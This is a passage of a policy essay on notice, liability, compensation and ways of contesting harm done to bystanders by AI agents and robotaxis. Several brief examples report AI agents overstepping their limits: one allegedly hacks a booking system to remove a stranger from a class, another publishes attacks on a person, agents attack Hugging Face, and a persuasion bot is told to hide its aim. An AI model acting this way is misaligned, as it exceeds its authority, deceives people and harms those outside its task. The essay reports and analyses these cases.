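The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction from the AI label. The label may have had so little effect because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, since at least 98% of every group, including those who saw no label, said so afterwards. That can't be the whole explanation, because the label also made no difference to people's views in the American experiment, where 95% of those who saw it believed an AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label.

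People who ignored the author may have been reasoning well, because a good argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. But someone who learns that a bot chose its facts to persuade her has a reason to discount them. This suggests that the information has to bear on the decision, a condition that step 1 leaves out. Knowing that an AI was writing mattered to Shambaugh because he had to decide whether an angry stranger might be dangerous. It matters much less to someone deciding what to think about a policy.

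Participants in the British experiment had to exchange at least two messages with the bot, but the stranger in the earlier example can ignore the bot. The result therefore does not show whether a label would help him decide whether to answer at all, which is its most obvious use for him. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that a deployer could misreport its aims, so they want disclosures of those aims to be binding and open to audit.

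A stronger warning doesn't always help either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but left them just as convinced they were right and no more willing to apologise. Only the users saw these banners. The bystanders were the people they had quarrelled with, who might have received an apology if the warning had worked.

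### What happened after factories had to report

In 1986, two years after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Larger factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release each year, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law doesn't require them to release less, but the EPA found that releases fell by 44% after reporting began, and by 58% between 1988 and 2005. Many people concluded that publicity alone had caused the decline.

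Much of the fall had other causes:

- **Factories dropped out of the figures.** A factory needn't report a chemical if it handles less than a certain amount, so one that slips just below the threshold seems to have stopped polluting. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, a 44% fall would shrink to about 26%.
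- **Waste moved.** According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, some companies released less on their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, so the total they produced didn't fall.
- **Ordinary regulation did some of the work.** *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a US Census Bureau working paper on oil refineries, found that they did become much cleaner. But the improvement was largely a by-product of rules that limited other kinds of air pollution.

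The effect left for disclosure to explain could be a modest part of that 26%, or close to zero. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out that data exist only for factories that had to report, so nobody can say exactly what they would have done without the requirement.

Some factories seem to have responded. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell report that after the government added new chemicals to the list, factories near their company's headquarters improved more than distant ones. Large factories did worse than small ones in areas with few other factories, but not in busier industrial areas, perhaps because a dominant employer can resist local pressure. These comparisons help show which factories respond to publicity, but not how much the average factory responds.

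Researchers have also looked for an effect on house prices, since people might pay less to live near a factory once they learn it is dirty. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* found no significant effect when the first figures came out. But *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that median prices in affected areas fell by 2 to 3% after power plants and several other industries joined the inventory in 1998. That change caused a large jump in reported pollution, which may have been easier to notice than the original figures.

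A public register of robotaxi injuries could fail in the same ways. If companies had to report only injuries above some level of severity, what appeared on the register would depend heavily on who judged the severity. If they had to report only injuries involving cars they operated themselves, they could avoid reporting many injuries by handing the riskiest routes to a contractor.

### Ignored warnings and changed products

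California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to harmful amounts of about 900 listed chemicals. According to Scientific American, the law covers air emissions as well as products, so a factory's neighbours can be entitled to a warning along with its customers.

The warnings appear on so many things that people often ignore them, and *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* finds significant evidence that they have done little to inform the public or change its behavior. The Cato Institute's *Too Much Questionable Information* adds that other people overreact to them. The duty to warn about carcinogens starts at a very low lifetime risk, one in 100,000. In the example city, a resident faces that same risk of serious injury from the fleet every year.

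Risk over seventy years: 70 × 1/100,000 = about 1 in 1,400.

By this standard, every street that the self-driving cars use would need a warning sign. The human drivers they replaced were twice as dangerous, so their streets would have needed signs too, and people would soon have stopped reading them.

Yet Proposition 65 seems to have made products safer. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports on interviews with 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Of these, 78% said the law had led businesses to change their products, and 63% of the manufacturers said it also affected what they sold outside California. Their main reason was that they hated the idea of a label saying their product contained a carcinogen. The sample is small, and executives may like to describe themselves as responsive.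 The same research team found that levels of certain listed chemicals in people's bodies had fallen in California and nationwide. This fits with companies having changed their products everywhere, but it also leaves no unaffected state to compare California with.

Lawsuits surely helped. Private parties can sue businesses that fail to warn, and the Los Angeles Times (2020) counted 829 settlements worth $35 million in 2018, or about $42,000 each on average. OEHHA's *Informing Californians' Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures*, the state agency's account of its own law, says that some companies changed their products only after such lawsuits. Lawsuits also help explain why there are so many warnings. If a business thinks it has a one in 100 chance of paying a $42,000 settlement, any sign that costs less than $420 is worth putting up, even if there is no danger.

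Proposition 65 changed companies' behavior because its label embarrassed them. An AI label doesn't embarrass anyone, so deployers have little reason to change their agents to avoid it. The British chatbot experiment suggests that publishing an agent's instructions might give them more reason. People who saw the bot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, while the plain AI label had no such effect. If the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had been required to publish its instructions from the start, including the one about not backing down, the operator might have chosen different ones.

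### Why one reader can be enough

A bystander may benefit just as much from a notice if a regulator, a journalist, an insurer or a neighbour acts on it, but Step 3 assumes that she has to act on it herself. The refinery study concluded that, if disclosure did make companies cleaner, the most likely reason was that state and local governments used the figures. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, water suppliers cut their violations by as much as 40% in the ten years after they had to start sending out the confusing reports. They may have feared complaints, or having to measure the water and record the results may have helped them find problems sooner.

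That second possibility matters for AI agents because a company may not know that its cars handle wheelchairs badly if it has never counted the failures. Having to publish the number would require it to count them.

A notice that helps people contest a policy also needs to reach only a few of them, whereas one that helps people avoid a risk has to reach everyone exposed to it. If one in 50,000 residents of the example city read a register of robotaxi injuries, it would have twenty readers, and one of them might report on it for a newspaper.

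That reader could learn that the faulty policy puts wheelchair users at higher than average risk, which no wheelchair user could discover from experience. Under that policy, the city's 10,000 wheelchair users should expect two serious injuries a year between them, compared with 0.1 if they faced only the average risk.

Chance of two or more injuries in a year at the average risk: about 1 in 200.

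Two injuries in a single year would therefore be good evidence that something was wrong, as long as the register listed wheelchair users separately.

Intermediaries can do this only with usable data, which is why IIHS could check Waymo's safety record but not its competitors'. The TRI lists how much of a chemical a factory released but not how toxic it is. *Information Disclosure Policy* says the inventory is so large and complex that interpreting the raw data takes expertise, so some states published their own analyses. Early research suggested that the TRI reduced health risks most in states with strong programmes of this kind.

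Intermediaries also lose interest. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, ran a website that turned TRI data into simple scores, but later closed it. Lawyers look for cases that bring settlements, which may not be the cases a few thousand wheelchair users need them to take. So a city that relies on a register should probably pay someone to read it.

This reply doesn't apply to a lamp on a car, because a journalist can't do much with a turquoise light. But it refutes step 3 as a general claim.

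### Telling people who can do nothing about it

Some people think notice can matter even when the person who receives it can't use it. Ethel Dotson had lived near several oil refineries in Richmond, California, for 53 years. *Toxic ignorance and right-to-know in biomonitoring results communication* describes how she and other residents took vials of her blood to a state laboratory and demanded that officials test it for dioxin and other pollutants. "I have a right to know what's in my body," she said. She couldn't have removed any dioxin the test found, but her claim doesn't depend on being able to.

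Notice plausibly matters even when people can't act on it. Someone whose flatmate secretly reads her diary has a complaint even if the reading changes nothing, partly because she was wrong about what was happening in her own home. Doctors tell patients about diseases that nobody can treat, and a company that creates a risk surely owes people at least as much honesty as a doctor who only discovers one.

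If useless bad news only makes people anxious, that is a reason to let them decline it and to avoid repeating it constantly. Some patients ask not to know, and it would be unkind to insist. But neither point justifies deciding for people that they wouldn't want the information.

If notice is a matter of respect, it has to include the facts that matter. The label in the British experiment was accurate, but people who saw only that label didn't know that the bot had instructions to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so. Similarly, "this vehicle is driving itself" is true but omits that the company expects its cars to injure ten people this year. The woman who was ranked has perhaps the strongest claim to notice, because unless somebody tells her, she will never learn that an agent had anything to do with why nobody called her.

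Being honest with people about a risk doesn't show that it is fair to expose them to it. Uber could have put up posters in Tempe explaining that its software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and sending out the car would still have been wrong.

### Who has to get out of the way

Notice can harm the people it is supposed to help. Suppose a company could spend $2 million on fixing the software that lets its delivery robots block the pavement, but instead publishes a map of where they block it. The city's 10,000 wheelchair users then each spend an extra five minutes a day going around those places.

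Time lost in a year: 10,000 × 5 minutes × 365 = about 304,000 hours.

If people's time is valued at $15 an hour, the detours cost $4.6 million a year, more than twice the price of the fix, and the company pays none of it. If half the wheelchair users gave up and stayed at home, collisions with them would fall by about half, and the company could present this as a safety improvement. The TRI similarly imposed a cost on some homeowners near power plants, whose houses lost 2 to 3% of their value.

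The burden also falls unevenly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure is most helpful to the people who need it least, because using information takes education, time and money. A resident with a car and a flexible job can avoid a street at rush hour more easily than a cleaner who walks to work.

But the problem is that giving notice lets the company skip other precautions. A "wet floor" sign is reasonable while somebody fetches a mop, and becomes an excuse only if nobody does. A deployer should owe bystanders the same care after giving notice as before, and shouldn't be able to argue in court that an injured pedestrian assumed the risk by seeing the sign. Under that rule, a map of robot routes is a small extra help for people who want it.

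This objection is much weaker against notice that identifies who is responsible or helps people contest a policy. Such notice puts pressure on the deployer, which is why companies tend to resist it. Filing complaints and attending council meetings still takes up bystanders' evenings, but nobody has to change their route to work.

### Scoring four kinds of notice

The scores below range from 0 (no help) to 3 (most of what a bystander needs). They are rough judgments, based on the assumption that the notice is accurate and that the public register lists each operator's agents with their routes, mileage and injuries, including separate figures for groups such as wheelchair users.

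| Notice | Avoiding the risk | Adapting to the agent | Identifying who is responsible | Contesting the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on a car | 0: she sees it too late | 1: the driver's gaze means nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Plate with contact details | 0 | 0 | 3 if she can read it, otherwise 0 | 1: she knows whom to complain about |
| AI label on an email | 2: he can delete it unanswered, but it has already arrived | 1: he knows a machine is writing, but is about as easy to persuade | 0 unless it names the owner | 0 |
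| Public register | 1: useful only if she has another route | 0 | 2: she needs a number or name to look up | 3 if somebody reads it |

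## What is owed when nobody could consent

Suppose a robotaxi in the example city turns across a crossing and breaks a man's hip. A register of injuries is little use to him once he is in hospital. He never agreed to the cars, and nobody could practicably have asked him. Asking what his consent would have done for him helps show what the company owes him.

Asking for consent would have let a bystander refuse the risk, set conditions, and usually change their mind later. The duties to take reasonable care, pay for injuries, let people challenge what an agent did, and report incidents publicly could each do part of this for bystanders, but none of them gives anybody a veto.

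### Taking reasonable care

If pedestrians could turn down individual robotaxi companies, most would presumably refuse one that had never tested its cars around prams. A duty of care protects them without anyone having to ask for their consent, and it covers strangers as well as customers. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (California Legislature, 2025).

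A pedestrian has no say in how much care is enough. The company decides that first, and a court may disagree years later. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI companies liable without proof of fault if the courts see AI as socially useful. An injured person would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the agent, which is hard while people still disagree about what careful testing involves. Some cases will be easier to prove. Law professor Anat Lior points out that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

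Careful companies also injure people. If the company in the example city took every sensible precaution and still expected ten serious injuries a year, a duty of care would not require it to give the injured people anything.

### Blaming the agent

A company might also say that its agent acted on its own. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars this defense for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule therefore applies to someone running an agent at home as well as to large companies. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions cases in which AI coaxed children into harming themselves, so the law's sponsors weren't thinking mainly of bystanders, but bystanders can use it too.

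AB 316 removes the excuse that "the agent did it", but it doesn't make anyone liable. Defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm, that someone else shares the blame, or that they couldn't have foreseen it. The last argument could bring back much of the old excuse, since "nobody could have predicted what the agent would do" is fairly close to it. A court could reply that a company that releases an agent knowing it is unpredictable can foresee some kind of harm, even if it can't foresee exactly what.

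### Why bystanders can sue the manufacturer

Product liability can provide compensation without proof of carelessness. In April 1962 Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler station wagon in California when a witness saw sparks underneath it. The car swerved across the road and hit another car. Elmore and Anna May Waters, who was in the other car, sued. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had probably come loose because of bad fastenings or faulty metal. The trial judge dismissed the case before the jury could decide.

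The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969). California already held manufacturers strictly liable to users of their products, so a user injured by a defect didn't have to prove carelessness. The court extended this rule to bystanders such as Waters and let them sue the dealer as well as the manufacturer. It reasoned that buyers can at least inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, while bystanders ordinarily can do neither, so any difference in legal protection should favor bystanders.

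The manufacturer had made Waters no promise, but the court thought this didn't matter because the law imposes strict liability whether or not anybody agreed to it. The lack of a contract therefore doesn't bar a claim by someone who never had a chance to consent. In *Caruth v. Mariani*, a later court noted that every state with strict product liability had extended it to bystanders whenever the question arose.

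The Rambler probably had a manufacturing fault that other Ramblers didn't have. A robotaxi that brakes late may be doing what every other car in the fleet would do, in which case the man with the broken hip has to show that the design was defective. Many American states require him to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings back many of the arguments about carelessness that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

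Lawmakers could also limit customers' right to sue developers without limiting bystanders' right to do so. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a proposal to give developers immunity in exchange for safety measures, but only from claims by people who have a contract with them. A company that bought an agent could accept those terms, while a stranger harmed by the agent could still sue. This distinction seems sensible because only the buyer could have turned the product down.

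### Whether a warning sign reduces a claim

The company might point to a sign at the crossing that said "Robotaxis operate here" and argue that the man accepted the danger by walking past it. Lawyers call this defence assumption of risk. The standard example is a baseball spectator who knows that balls sometimes fly into the stands and buys a ticket anyway.

The man at the crossing is in a different position because the sign warned him that there would be robotaxis, but not that one might turn across him while he had priority. He also had to cross somewhere, whereas nobody has to go to a baseball game. If the sign defeated his claim, the company could shift the losses from its mistakes onto pedestrians just by putting up a sign.

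A more specific warning can reduce what an injured bystander is owed. Suppose a barrier outside a delivery depot has a sign that warns of reversing robots and points to a safe path, and a man climbs over it to save a minute and is injured. California's general rule makes an exception for injuries that people bring on themselves, and courts there usually reduce the payment by the person's share of the blame. If a jury found him 20% responsible for a $1 million injury, he would get $800,000. His claim is reduced because he ignored an easy and safe alternative, and merely having seen the sign wouldn't be enough to reduce it.

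Similarly, under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a warning can't make a defective product safe, and no contract can remove an injured person's claim. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Under the directive, manufacturers are also supposed to allow for children and for users who lose concentration, so it would be odd to let them expect more of pedestrians, who never chose the product.

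### The EU's new product rules

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation, whether or not they were using it.

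A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour its product learns after release and for updates it controls. A robotaxi company that builds cars for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

The man would still have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect injured him, but several rules would help him:

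- If he shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the car obviously malfunctioned or broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. This includes failing to keep logs that the law requires.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect was likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works.
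- A court can treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could help a great deal with a fleet in which every car runs the same software.

The company can challenge any of these presumptions with its own evidence. It can also avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge couldn't have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so people injured because a car lacked a better sensor couldn't win just by showing that another company's car had one.

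Wheelchair users may face an extra difficulty. The directive requires courts to consider the needs of the group for whom the product is intended, which for a robotaxi means its passengers. A wheelchair user on the pavement isn't in that group, so she would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect cars that recognise wheelchairs. She should win that argument, but the directive could have made it easier.

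The rules mostly cover manufacturers and importers. If a supermarket buys delivery robots and sends them out carelessly, the people the robots hit must rely on each country's ordinary fault rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October over reviving it.

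Each country also has to write the new product rules into its own law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that Austria's parliament still hadn't received a government bill on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

### Two injuries under three systems

A third way to pay people is a no-fault fund, which compensates anyone with a covered injury without requiring proof of carelessness or a product defect. One such fund in the US has paid more than $4 billion for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) want manufacturers to finance a similar system for accidents involving automated vehicles. *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*, a Stanford Law School page, compares the system to workers' compensation. According to Jotwell, it would begin once highly automated vehicles made up 25% of the fleet.

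Here is how the man with the broken hip would fare under each system, compared with a freelance translator who loses a $20,000 contract because an agent published a false accusation that she copied her work, much as the matplotlib agent attacked Scott Shambaugh:

| System | Man whose hip a robotaxi broke | Translator whom an agent accused |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | He must show that the company was careless | She must find the operator and usually show carelessness about the truth |
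| Strict product liability | He must show that the car was defective | She probably gets nothing under the EU directive |
| No-fault fund | He must show that a robotaxi injured him | She gets something only if the fund covers false statements |

The no-fault fund is best for the injured man, especially if his injury is less serious. In court, he might have to spend $150,000 on expert evidence about driving software for an even chance of winning.

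Expected gain from suing over a hip worth $1,000,000: $500,000 − $150,000 = $350,000.

Expected gain from suing over a wrist worth $60,000: $30,000 − $150,000 = −$120,000.

The bystander would sue over a hip injury but not a wrist injury, so the company would never pay for most small injuries, however careless it had been. A compensation fund could pay for both within weeks, though workers' compensation schemes typically pay less for pain and suffering than a court would award.

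Funds can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose two companies drive the same distance, and one injures two people a year while the other injures eight. If each injury costs $1 million and the companies contribute according to mileage, each pays $5 million. The careful company loses $3 million by taking part, and the careless one saves $3 million. If joining is voluntary, the careful company will leave. Charging each company for its own injuries would solve this. So would copying the US oil spill fund, which pays victims when those responsible can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from them.

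The translator is much worse off. Strict liability under the EU directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to property or private data. It excludes purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination, so it wouldn't help the translator or the woman whom the recruiter's agent ranked. The directive also leaves out free software that nobody supplied commercially, which many agents run on. American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service, so product liability may not help the translator in the United States either.

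A fault claim suits her better, and in California the operator couldn't defend against it by saying that the agent wrote the accusation on its own. But she has to find the operator first. European countries already have funds that pay people injured by drivers whom nobody can trace, and a similar fund could pay people harmed by anonymous agents. It would be much harder to run, because somebody would have to decide whether the accusation was false and whether it made her lose the contract, whereas an X-ray can confirm a broken hip. Haykel also points out that nobody has enough data on harm from agents to set contributions sensibly.

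### Whether payment makes the risk permissible

People who are asked to consent to a risk can set terms, and compensation gives bystanders some of the terms they might have set. One could object that compensation doesn't make it permissible to impose a risk without consent. If somebody borrows your car without asking, crashes it and buys you a new one, they still shouldn't have taken it. If paying for injuries were enough, a rich enough company would be allowed to injure anyone it liked.

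The objection is correct that payment alone can't make a risk permissible, but a defender of compensation doesn't have to claim that it can. A robotaxi policy is permissible, if at all, because it lowers the danger for the people it affects, shares the remaining risk fairly, and has the approval of a legitimate authority. Some people will still get hurt, and if the company keeps the profits and leaves them with the bills, it treats them unfairly even if it was right to run the cars. So payment can be necessary without being sufficient, and a company that commits to it beforehand is offering the city a different and better policy.

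This reply seems correct, but it shows why compensation can't be the only duty. Suppose a software update costing $3 million a year would prevent 1.9 injuries a year among wheelchair users.

Cost of paying for the injuries: 1.9 × $1,000,000 = $1.9 million.

Saving from leaving the fault alone: $3 million − $1.9 million = $1.1 million.

It is cheaper for the company to compensate injured people than to fix the software. A duty of care may not change this, because American courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. But a wheelchair user given the choice might well refuse to take the risk for that amount of compensation, and the payment does nothing for anyone who dies. Somebody therefore needs the power to order the company to fix the software or stop using it.

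Regulators have this power over robotaxis, as California's freeway order showed, and courts can sometimes use it elsewhere. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI on behalf of the public over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) asks the court to order the company to remove the danger and pay penalties.

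### Challenging what an agent did

Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person could hardly sue over it, and a few dollars next month wouldn't be much use, because they needed the place back before the class began.

A way to challenge an agent's act restores some of the control that consent would have given, because the affected person can object and have somebody act on the objection. Even a perfect procedure can't prevent the first mistake, so challenges work best when the act is reversible. The translator mainly needs the operator to withdraw the accusation, and the ranked woman needs a person to look at her profile again. A challenge can't undo the man's broken hip, although he can ask to see the car's recording.

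Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential act an identifier that outsiders can quote when they complain. The organisation would have to say who reviews complaints, what evidence it keeps and what it can put right, and keep that evidence long enough for people to discover what happened. Nobody should need access to the agent's controls to get a record corrected. If an act can't be undone, the system should check it more carefully beforehand. These proposals seem right, but an identifier only helps people who receive it. If someone lost a gym place because an agent changed a booking, the gym would have to tell them that an agent had made the change.

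Published work on agents has little to say about any of this. The audit of 63 public papers and documents mentioned earlier also looked for clear descriptions of other features:

| Feature | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| Records for monitoring what the agent did | 37 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to contest an action | 1 |

An agent that simply tried its task again didn't count, since sending a second email doesn't take back the first. Another 38 documents mentioned some form of recovery without enough detail to show what it could repair.

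The audit covers only what the public can see in documents that Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose for their detail about how agents run, so it can't show how often such controls exist. The imbalance may have an innocent explanation, since developers need records to find bugs and researchers need them to score results. But a detailed log that only the deployer can read may not help the person it is about, and it could make things worse if the deployer points to it as proof of accountability and offers nothing else.

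### Reporting incidents

Reporting supplies some of the information that people would have needed before agreeing, but it reaches the city as a whole, usually after somebody has been hurt. A council or regulator can then use it to withdraw permission that individual residents never had the chance to refuse. The person who was hurt gets little from it, except perhaps evidence that the same thing has happened to others.

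It can protect the next person sooner if companies also report near misses, such as the one behind the woman with the headphones. Suppose there are 50 near misses for every serious injury. Among the example city's 10,000 wheelchair users, the monthly figures would be:

Near misses if they faced only the average risk: 0.1 × 50 ÷ 12 = about 0.4.

Near misses under the faulty policy: 2 × 50 ÷ 12 = about 8.

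A regulator could spot the problem within a month or two, quite possibly before the cars had seriously injured any wheelchair user. With injury reports alone, it might have to wait a year.

Haykel suggests a federal reporting programme for failures and harms involving AI agents, which would also provide the data that a compensation fund needs. The programme would be harder to run for software agents than for cars. A robotaxi's sensors record how close it came to a pedestrian, but the deployer of a recruiting agent may never learn that the agent rejected somebody unfairly. The programme would also have to accept reports from bystanders, who can report only what they notice.

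Companies have a reason to report as little as possible, because an honest report of a near miss could be used against them in a later lawsuit. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties. Robotaxi companies could report near misses the same way, with the regulator publishing the totals. This might protect them from some fines, but it shouldn't reduce what they owe the man with the broken hip, who had no say in the arrangement.
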